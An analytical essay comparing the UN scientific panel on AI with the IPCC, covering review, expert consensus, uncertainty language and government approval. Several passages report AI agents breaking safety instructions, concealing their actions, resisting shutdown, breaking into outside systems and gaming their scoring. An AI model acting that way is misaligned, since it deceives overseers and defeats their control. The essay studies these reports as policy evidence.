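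The Panel's immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but does not recommend any.

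The publicity was less careful than the document itself. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took the headline *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) from that line. The document made no recommendations, but the UN's own news service presented it as a call for action in an article that Global Issues reprinted as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Journalists simplify IPCC reports too, but delegates approve IPCC summaries line by line, and one of them might well have objected to the sentence about unravelling.

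The most detailed criticism came two weeks later. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents' harmful shortcuts were not mysterious, because OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They ask why the Panel chose this incident first and why it treated agents as a new kind of problem. They also object to its language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it then likens the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology. The critics would rather start from companies' legal liability, which they think already justifies action without appeal to disputed catastrophes.

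Some of this criticism is unfair to the Panel. The same note on language attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The Panel also discusses liability, which it could not have recommended because its mandate forbids prescribing policy. But the critics have a point about emphasis. The press release says that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them, the same habit Salvaggio had complained about in the July report.

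The panel probably chose this incident because two companies had disclosed what happened and an outside investigator had published a report, which is rare. A panel that has to write within weeks will tend to pick the best-documented case, and for AI that is usually one that companies have chosen to document.

### The cost of lighter review

Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES, the biodiversity platform, allow extensive review of drafts. An IPBES cycle takes about three years. The Panel has promised to post later versions of its unedited brief alongside the old ones.

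More review would not have guaranteed accuracy. The IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers remained through every round of comments and stood for nearly three years before the IPCC withdrew it. The damage from an error depends partly on how long it stands, and the Panel can correct a brief within days. But readers who saw the first version during the General Assembly may never look at the corrected one.

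Review would probably have helped more with framing. Tucker and colleagues object to how undisputed facts were selected and worded, and an outside reader could have raised these objections in an afternoon. In an IPCC review, the authors would have had to publish a response. Even a two-week open comment period would have given the Panel most of that benefit, though it would have delayed the report past the week when world leaders were in New York.

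Buck and colleagues cite research in which AI agents complete systematic literature reviews in hours instead of months. They caution that a literature review is only part of the IPCC's product, which also includes the shared understanding that hundreds of researchers reach through debate and governments' acceptance of the result. If they are right, a panel could speed up its literature review with little loss, but it may lose some of its authority if it also shortens the debate.

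### Whether speed can help a panel

Some people see the speed of AI as an advantage because its harms may be sudden enough to force a response. Climate change harmed people gradually and often far from the main emitters, which made it easy for governments to postpone action. Two days after the Panel's brief, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Few climate events, if any, seem to have brought a scientist to the Council so quickly.

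Attention does not always lead to action, however, and slowness was only one of the obstacles to action on climate. Governments also hesitated because cutting emissions imposes costs now on powerful industries, for benefits that are spread across the world. Limits on AI would impose similar costs on developers. The usual example of a quick response is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But only a few companies made the chemicals responsible, and they could expect to sell substitutes. AI also causes gradual harms, such as the loss of entry-level jobs or of skills that people stop practising, and faster development won't necessarily make these easier to see.

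A better argument is that rapid development produces evidence sooner. Climate scientists needed more than a decade after 1990 to attribute most recent warming to greenhouse gases with any confidence. Forecasts about AI can fail within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses forecasts that a METR researcher made early in 2026 for the end of that year. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, the researcher already considered the forecasts much too conservative. A panel that reported every year could check its previous report in this way, and readers would soon learn how far to trust the panel.

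Rapid development also outpaces the tests used to measure AI. In May 2026, fourteen months after METR introduced its measure, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not evaluate some models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

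Evidence about AI's effects on people comes more slowly, however fast the technology develops. If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, models on sale at the end of a year-long clinical trial of chatbot use could handle tasks eight times as long as the models tested could. Employment records take time to collect, and economists need several years of them to separate the effect of AI from that of an ordinary downturn. This is one reason Pouget and colleagues want to split the work between two reports. A labour economist who begins a study when the Panel publishes one annual report may have results in time for the third.

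## Whether there is a scientific consensus on AI to report

Governments trust the IPCC partly because it can report that climate scientists broadly agree, and critics of an "IPCC for AI" say that AI researchers have no such agreement. Yoshua Bengio partly conceded this in the February 2026 session transcribed by Digital Watch, saying that, perhaps unlike in climate science, "the scientists themselves don't always agree" on what to expect or how to interpret existing research.

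### How IPCC authors reach agreement

Each IPCC chapter team meets several times over the assessment cycle and argues over its findings, without voting, until it has wording its members can accept. The teams keep their wording comparable between chapters by following the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

For each finding, the team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and expert agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence usually means several independent lines of good research with consistent results. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team also gives the finding either a probability or a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If only one rating is at the top, the team still gives a probability or confidence level where it can. If the evidence is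 limited and agreement is low, it reports only those two ratings.

Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is valid, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against treating it as a probability. Authors have a separate set of terms for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
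| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

IPCC authors often use the likelihood and confidence scales in the same sentence. In 2021 the IPCC gave the very likely range of climate sensitivity as 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence), meaning it was surer of the lower limit than of the upper one.

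Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Each finding needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the team got from the evidence to its judgement.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* points out that the IPCC has not updated the scheme since 2010, although critics say that authors applied it inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales are unclear. The IPCC's *Box 1.1, Figure 1* shows that the sixth assessment used the same approach.

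### What consensus can hide

The IPCC has linked its authority to consensus from the beginning. In the foreword to the 1990 report, John Houghton, who co-chaired Working Group I, acknowledged that the authors had not been able to accommodate a minority of opinions, but called the report an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* quotes this passage and describes an ambiguity that the IPCC has never resolved. Some observers think its findings include only what nearly every expert would accept, while others think they capture the full range of expert opinion.

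In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because research on it was new and uncertain. The American climate scientist James Hansen blamed "scientific reticence". Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainties more than they needed consensus. The 2013 report raised the range to 26 to 82 centimetres for a similar period.

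By 2021 the IPCC had a category for such cases called low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which includes those whose probability "is low or not well known". It wrote, with low confidence, that a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

Hulme also reviews the arguments over whether to seek consensus at all. Defenders of consensus assume that the same evidence will lead trained people to the same conclusion. In a test of this published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Critics also say that a group that must agree will agree too early, and that making minority views visible would make its conclusions more trustworthy. IPCC rules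 allow formal minority reports on the Summary for Policymakers, but members rarely use them.

Hulme cites the philosopher Boaz Miller, who holds that a consensus is a sign of knowledge when the people who agree share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence appear to converge, and the group is socially diverse. Hulme thinks that even the IPCC has trouble meeting these conditions because it includes so many disciplines.

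### What AI experts say in surveys

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

The wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the date was 2116. A survey only a year earlier had put the date for the first question at 2060. Answers that depend this much on phrasing are a poor basis for using the IPCC's likelihood scale.

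Smaller surveys from 2025 show similar divisions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, asked 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Seventy-six per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, while the chief executives of several AI developers were predicting such systems within a few years.

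Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts rejecting an argument they have never examined, although the sample was small.

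In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, published in 2025, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This gives some support to Miller's condition about diversity, because a panel's composition could change what it agrees on.

Comparing AI researchers with climate scientists can easily be unfair. In a survey by Bart Verheggen and colleagues, published in 2014, about 90% of respondents with more than ten peer-reviewed climate papers agreed that greenhouse gases were the main cause of recent warming. That question was about the past, while most AI surveys are about the future. Climate scientists disagree more about the future. When the *Guardian* asked 380 IPCC authors and editors in 2024 how much the world would warm, almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C and almost half expected at least 3°C.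 But their disagreement is partly about what governments will do, and hardly any of them doubt that more emissions mean more warming.

### Facts, forecasts and values

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores, whether or not they have helped anyone, and that models are learning to game the scoring. The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

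The two sides agree on more than these positions suggest. Kapoor and his co-authors also expect rapid progress and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones, a concern similar to the worry about models that learn to satisfy a scorer. The two sides differ mainly on whether they expect rapid gains in capability to give AI systems power over people before institutions adapt. It should be clear by the end of 2029 whether Christiano's estimate of three years was too short.

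Disagreements about what AI can do now tend to be shorter-lived. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the trial's design stopped working when researchers turned to tools from late 2025, because participants did not want to do their normal tasks without AI and so dropped out or changed what they worked on. This is good evidence that programmers had come to value the tools, but weaker evidence of how much the tools sped them up.

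Forecasts are harder to reconcile because experts can disagree for different reasons. In July 2026 Bengio told journalists that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. The survey of economists in his Panel's report suggests otherwise, because giving them a shared scenario resolved little of their disagreement. In its note on the survey, the Panel says the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI. This fits Kapoor and his co-authors' position better than Bengio's explanation.

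The Panel is also unclear about what the economists predicted. In the main text, AI's contribution to growth in American total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) is about 1.2% a year by 2030. In the footnote, 1.2% is the growth in that productivity from all causes, which would be close to the American average since the Second World War. So the economists may have predicted that AI will roughly double productivity growth or that it will barely change it.

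People who agree on a forecast can also want different policies. Two experts who both put the risk of a catastrophe at 5% may disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify it. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were divided on whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. Bengio told the journalists that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing and that mixing them distorts the truth.

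The IPCC has not always managed to separate measurements from moral judgments. Hulme lists the value of a human life among its controversies. In 1995, economists in Working Group III used estimates that put a much lower value on a life in a poor country than on one in a rich country, because people with lower incomes can pay less to avoid danger. The economists considered this a measurement, but many governments saw it as a moral claim. An AI panel would face the same problem if it compared, for example, deaths from a cyberattack with the medical benefits of faster AI development.

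### Loss of control on the IPCC's scales

The sentence "AI agents will escape human control" shows how the IPCC's rules would work for AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues want findings that are general enough to reflect the evidence but specific enough to mean something, and this one is too vague. It gives no date, and "escape" could mean anything from an afternoon outside a test environment to a permanent loss of control over society. IPCC authors would have to break it up, perhaps like this:

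| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Possible wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents have broken safety instructions, both in tests and outside them | Robust | High | A statement of fact |
| No existing method guarantees that advanced agents will follow instructions | Medium | High | High confidence |
| The risk of losing control of an agent grows as people supervise it less | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
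| AI agents will permanently escape human control by 2035 | Limited | Low | Limited evidence, low agreement |

Experts could dispute the middle two rows. The first is fairly secure because several laboratories have reported such behaviour and the break-in at Hugging Face is well documented.

The last row gets no level of confidence, not even "very low", because the guidance rules out that scale when the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or impossible to measure. Authors could not call the outcome "about as likely as not" either, since that phrase means a probability of 33–66% and they may not use it to express ignorance. A survey of experts could in principle supply a probability, but under the guidance authors should have high confidence in any probability they report. Few could claim high confidence if the answers were as scattered as those Grace and colleagues collected.

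The IPCC's rules still let authors assess a cause and its effect separately. For example, they might report high confidence that people could lose control of an agent that met the three conditions Bengio named after the break-in, and state separately that nobody knows how often these conditions will occur together in more powerful systems. The guidance recommends this approach for outcomes with severe consequences, and asks authors to explain which factors and indicators matter. A government could watch for those indicators even without an estimate of the probability.

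The Panel's wording in its July report, which the United Nations published, is close to the first three rows. Its statement that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" matches the second row. The Panel also writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain agency, without saying how sure it is. On the largest danger, it writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is compatible with a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. The Panel uses "likely" only in the everyday sense.

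The Panel never makes the claim in the last row, so it did not exaggerate on this point, but it also does not tell readers how weak the evidence for that claim is. Near the end, it lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not among them, though this may mean little because the Panel calls the seven areas examples. The Panel does describe keeping agents controllable as an unsolved problem, but that is a statement about methods, not about how likely a catastrophe is.

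### The Panel's broad consensus

The Panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous".

Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, described the agreement differently at the launch. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre, and called the report "the minimum we all agree on". In Hulme's terms, this is the lowest common denominator. It is also hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, since every member would endorse a minimum they all agreed on.

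Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel presents a "smoothed broad consensus". They expect 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think the value of an independent panel lies in showing those disagreements. They want the Panel to explain what counts as consensus, how it decides when members differ, and what happens to minority views. They also recommend that it use calibrated language, as the IPCC does.

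The charge is only partly fair, because the Panel does report disagreement in the literature. It cites economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly all work, and it notes that experts dispute how much AI influenced particular elections. However, it records no disagreement among its own members.

The best example of smoothing is the opening statement of the chapter on AI science, that the field is advancing towards agent networks "and, ultimately, self-improving systems". At the launch, co-chair Bengio called self-improvement "just one plausible scenario" and said he was agnostic about how soon it might come. He mentioned researchers who think progress has reached a plateau, though he added that there is no evidence for this. He gave journalists a more careful account of the uncertainty than governments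 got in the chapter's main takeaway. Ressa's theory that negotiation removes the more alarming claims does not explain the chapter's opening statement.

Haste may explain it better, since Ressa said that the members, who had never worked together before, wrote the report in about a month and a half. They do well on Miller's condition of diversity, as they come from 37 countries and nearly half are women. His condition of shared standards of evidence is harder for a group of computer scientists, physicians, economists, a philosopher and a journalist to meet in a few weeks.

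The IPCC also smooths over dissent, but it gives readers more ways to notice. They can follow a traceable account from the evidence to the finding, and read the reviewers' objections with the authors' answers. The Panel could easily copy some of this. A footnote recording that three members considered a finding too strong would take a minute to read, and the interim International AI Safety Report printed Ireland's dissent about its tone. Calibrated language would take more work, and IPCC authors have applied it inconsistently even with years to prepare.

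### Whether AI researchers can agree

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the NeurIPS conference, the largest annual meeting of AI researchers, could help to build agreement. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. He thinks the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well but that no institution exists to form consensus. He wrote this before governments created the UN Panel.

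He suggests three pilots: a standing group that would work on consensus all year, a special track inviting papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey researchers' views, and conference debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after. One precedent is a 2022 survey in which Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers for their own views and their guesses about what others thought. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve practical problems. Some apparent disagreement or agreement may therefore come from misjudging what other people think.

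Bommasani acknowledges "immense disagreement" among AI experts, but he argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work through the IPCC, and that people with opposite views can still support the same measurements. His main examples are narrow questions that researchers could try to agree on, such as which safety tests are valid and whether regulators should identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report safety results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others call them a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside different measures. More evidence could settle much of this disagreement.

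His climate precedent is weaker than it seems, because climate scientists had an agreed theory to test while they argued. His proposed host, NeurIPS, also has problems. He admits that it depends heavily on industry funding but thinks its conflict-of-interest rules are adequate. Few labour economists or psychiatrists attend, so its consensus would cover AI models more than their effects. He also concedes that seeking consensus can exclude extreme possibilities from a report, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

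Experts can also agree on what nobody knows. Bommasani points out that researchers who disagree about open models have largely accepted that the right question is how much risk these models add to what people could already do without them. The Panel's list of gaps is similarly useful. In it, the Panel asks for developers to give national statistics offices more data, which would help settle disputes about jobs and productivity. The list is less useful to a government that must decide before the data arrive.

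Bengio replies to this by comparing AI risks with climate tipping points, which deserve attention without proof. The IPCC's work supports him, since in 2021 it reported a possible sea level rise of nearly two metres despite having low confidence in it. But the IPCC could explain how the ice might collapse and roughly how much the sea would rise. A great many AI scenarios cannot be ruled out, so a panel would need a test for which ones to include, such as whether researchers have observed each step on a smaller scale. Loss of control passes that test better than most, because AI agents have already resisted shutdown in laboratories and broken into outside systems.

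The Planned Obsolescence post is more hopeful about timing. It argues that scientists will almost certainly never have evidence on AI risks as robust as the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the climate, but that they may still agree soon enough to support serious technical standards. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. AI researchers have already settled some debates within a few years, such as whether people would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run unsupervised. However, those debates were about what developers would do, and they were settled when developers did it. Researchers cannot settle the likelihood of a permanent loss of control that way without risking one.

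Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) at the United Nations University are less optimistic. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, they write that what AI is and what effects it can have do "not yet have scientific consensus", and that policies without this foundation are liable to be "torn down and rebuilt". They draw on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described an early phase in which researchers have many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. They describe AI research in similar terms, though they do not say that it is in that phase.

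They also take from Kuhn the idea that inventions become established only once scientists agree on what they are and how to use them. AI fits this idea poorly, since more than a billion people use chatbots every week without such agreement. Their account of genetically modified crops is a better guide to what a consensus on AI might achieve. After decades of studies, bodies such as the World Health Organization concluded that the approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones. People still argue about the crops, but now often about ethics, economics and who should control them.

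## Government approval of the findings

Government delegates must approve every line of an IPCC report's Summary for Policymakers. The UN Panel has no such step. Some critics think governments have too much at stake in AI to agree on findings about it. Others think a panel that leaves governments out will struggle to influence them.

### How governments approve a summary

Governments endorse the parts of an IPCC report in different ways. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and adopt the longer text of a Synthesis Report section by section. They only accept the chapters of a working group's report, which under the IPCC's procedures (2013) means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail", and the authors remain responsible for the content of the chapters.

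The working group's co-chairs oversee the drafting of the summary, usually with two authors from each chapter. After governments submit their last written comments, the authors have about two weeks to revise the text, which is about 30 pages long. Drawing on interviews with participants and sessions she observed, Hughes (2024) reports in *The Politics of Approval* that delegates often receive the final draft a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Co-chairs time its release carefully because delegates have longer to prepare objections if they get it early and complain if they get it late.

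The approval session lasts about five days. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, with observer organisations and most of the authors behind them. A co-chair presides from a podium, next to the people who wrote the passage under discussion, and a screen shows the text with that passage highlighted in yellow. About 120 governments attend and about 40 take an active part, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a paper written for the founders of a planned panel on drug-resistant infections.

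A delegate who dislikes a sentence can ask the authors to explain it, reword it, cut it or add another finding from the chapters. Delegates must base their arguments on the underlying report or the IPCC's rules, and the chair presses them for exact wording. The authors then judge whether the new wording is consistent with their chapter and may refuse a change that contradicts it. They have much less power to refuse a change that only makes a sentence vaguer, because the vaguer sentence can still be consistent with the chapter. They also cannot keep a sentence that governments will not approve.

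If the argument drags on, the chair sends it to a contact group or a "huddle", where the objecting delegates and the authors work out new wording. They take it back to the full session, where anyone may still object. Small delegations are at a disadvantage because one person cannot attend two groups at once, and 104 of the 177 countries in Hughes's attendance figures typically sent only one person.

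The IPCC decides by consensus, but a government that cannot agree may ask to have its dissent recorded. This lets governments disagree without blocking the text, and gives the others some leverage over them. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation objected repeatedly to Working Group I's summary, stayed away from an informal meeting on the disputed text, and then objected to the wording that meeting produced. It dropped that objection when the alternative was a footnote naming only Saudi Arabia.

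Once a working group has approved a summary, the IPCC's full plenary cannot change it. The authors then edit their chapters where necessary to match the summary and list the changes in writing. By then, they have already checked the approved wording against their evidence.

### The figures deleted in 2014

Working Group III, which covers ways to limit climate change, brought its summary to Berlin in April 2014. The draft included figures that grouped countries by region or income and showed how much each group emitted. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries, and governments were negotiating its successor.

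In their written comments, developed countries generally wanted more emphasis on present and future emissions, and some pointed out how fast emissions in Asia had grown. Developing countries wanted the summary to stress historical emissions. Several with growing economies also opposed grouping countries by income, since such groups might weaken the Kyoto Protocol's division between developed and developing countries.

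A contact group met over three days but failed to agree, and governments then deleted the figures and the paragraphs about them. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) counts three. The summary's section on international cooperation also shrank from 677 words to 233. Opponents of income groups said openly that they objected because policymakers would use the summary in the climate negotiations.

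Governments could not remove the material from the chapters, and some of the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. This limited the damage only slightly. Authors told Hughes that hardly anyone except reviewers, other specialists and students reads a whole chapter.

### What approval buys

Officials who have spent a week negotiating the wording of an IPCC report find it hard to dispute that wording later. The Paris Agreement's five-yearly reviews rely on this. Governments use IPCC reports as the "best available science" and negotiate over how to respond to the findings rather than whether the planet is warming.

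Hughes and colleagues add that officials learn the subject by reviewing drafts. Some developing countries cannot afford their own national assessments, so they rely on the IPCC's when they set priorities and negotiate. But many governments benefit less because they do not review the drafts and send someone to the session who can make only general remarks.

Governments that approve a report's findings do not always support the report. In December 2018, two months after the IPCC's members had approved the summary of its special report on 1.5°C, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. Knowledge of the findings also may not spread beyond the delegates. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) found such a gap in the UK, which has taken a leading part in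 the IPCC since its early years.

### What approval costs

Approval sessions usually run through the last night and sometimes into an extra day. Delegates from poorer countries who travel on money from the IPCC's trust fund may have to leave before the end. Mach and colleagues compared the drafts of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments with the final versions and found that governments' review and approval had lengthened them by 17–53%.

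Government approval can also weaken the wording of findings. In March 2023, a draft sentence stated that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". After strong Saudi objections, it was changed to say that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than replacing them. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests 'Watered Down' the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* quotes both versions from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only media outlet allowed to watch the negotiations, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The revised sentence is true but omits that solar power is cheap.

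Mach and colleagues defend the process by counting the 886 changes made to Working Group II's 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the approval session, mostly in reply to written comments and mostly to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. The other 288 were made during the session and were more often meant to make the text relevant to policy or its examples more complete. Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II and helped write the study, calls approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*.

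The count is useful, but Field and his colleagues were classifying changes to a summary they had helped produce, which they chose because they knew it best. It was also less contentious than Working Group III's summary, which governments were cutting around the same time.

Findings that powerful governments dislike can survive the approval process. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed Working Group I's statements about cumulative emissions. These statements were the basis of the "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given limit. The three countries complained that a figure showing warming rising almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide ignored other gases. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of the carbon budget's history, the chapter's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it as they wrote.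 Governments did approve the carbon budget, though it was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass.

### Whether IPCC reports are too cautious

Pouget and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment paper, mention the accusation that the IPCC makes overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Its record partly supports the first part of the accusation, that the predictions are too optimistic.

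Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed studies that compared IPCC projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any model used for the 2007 report. Warming since 1990 stayed within the range projected in 2001, though near the top. The 1990 report, by contrast, had projected too much warming.

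Brysse and colleagues attribute the IPCC's caution to scientists rather than governments. They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their explanation fits the IPCC's process, because the projections come from chapters that governments do not edit. The report's scientists also chose to leave faster ice flow out of the 2007 sea-level range. If Brysse and colleagues are right, an AI panel could drop government approval and still be too cautious.

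The IPCC's projections look better when judged over a longer period. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison of projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements, which found the projections remarkably accurate. This doesn't show that the lower projection of 2001 was right, but it suggests that a decade or so is a short time in which to judge.

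*IPCC undersells climate 'emergency'* (Flinders University, 2019) describes research on the language of the IPCC's fifth assessment, which concluded that overstated uncertainty had obscured the main message, that society faces a climate emergency. However, calling something an emergency is partly a policy judgement, which the IPCC is not supposed to make.

The evidence that the IPCC's projections have been too cautious is fairly good up to about 2010 and mixed since, and most of it suggests that the caution comes from scientists. The evidence against governments concerns the summaries, where they delete findings and make others vaguer. Government approval causes only this second problem.

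### Whether approval could work for AI

Governments have approved climate findings despite large commercial interests in fossil fuels, so rivalry alone does not rule out approval. Pouget and colleagues make the narrower claim that AI's impacts are "more deeply entangled in geopolitical tensions and national strategic interests" than those of climate change.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that international bodies built on consensus cannot keep up with a fast-changing technology, and that UN resolutions on AI will have no force unless both the United States and China support them. The second point applies more to rules than to assessments, because nobody has to enforce a finding. But the two countries' support also matters for approving findings, because most of the leading models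 come from them, and under consensus either government could hold up a sentence about its own companies.

An AI panel's authors would also be in a weaker position than the IPCC's. Working Group I could defend the carbon budget because it was supported by a published literature and a well-understood physical relationship. The evidence for an AI summary would often be one company's figures, or a survey whose answers change with the wording of the question. A delegate could correctly object that this evidence was thin. A government that tests models in secret could contradict the authors with results they could not check.

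IPCC rules normally give governments at least eight weeks to review a draft, which is longer than the UN Panel took to write its July report.

These objections apply most strongly to line-by-line approval of every document. Some of the IPCC specialists Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that governments could approve the outline and review the drafts, then let the authors decide the final text. This would give officials a reason to read the report early without giving them a veto over its sentences. However, governments could disown the report more easily than an IPCC summary, because they would not have agreed to its wording.

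### How governments negotiated the UN Panel

The opposite criticism is that the UN Panel is known as an "IPCC for AI" but lacks the government involvement that gave the IPCC its authority. Pouget and colleagues warned of this a year before the Panel existed and urged the UN to involve member states deeply. They valued the arguing itself, because the officials who take part also sit in other negotiations and make policy at home. But they conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious when intergovernmental bodies were increasingly gridlocked.

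Hughes and colleagues likewise advise the founders of the panel on drug resistance that the people who must act on the findings should help to produce them. They quote Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, who said that many developing countries had no faith in an assessment unless their own experts and officials had taken part.

When governments negotiated the UN Panel, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide its administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating its experts. This is according to Tony Oweke, who had represented their bloc in UN talks on AI, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. He says richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke is hardly neutral, but even by his account, the developing countries asked for far less than line-by-line approval.

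Hughes's figures on the IPCC suggest why the two sides might see independence differently. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, including 34% from the United States, Germany and Britain. A country with many prominent scientists can influence a report through the people who write it. Countries with few can use the approval session to challenge how others have framed the problem, and India has become one of the most frequent speakers there. The UN Panel addresses this imbalance by drawing its members from many countries, but they do not speak for their governments.

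Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. It leaves the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules on report preparation, decision-making, experts' roles and conflicts of interest. At the IPCC, member states settle all of these rules in plenary.

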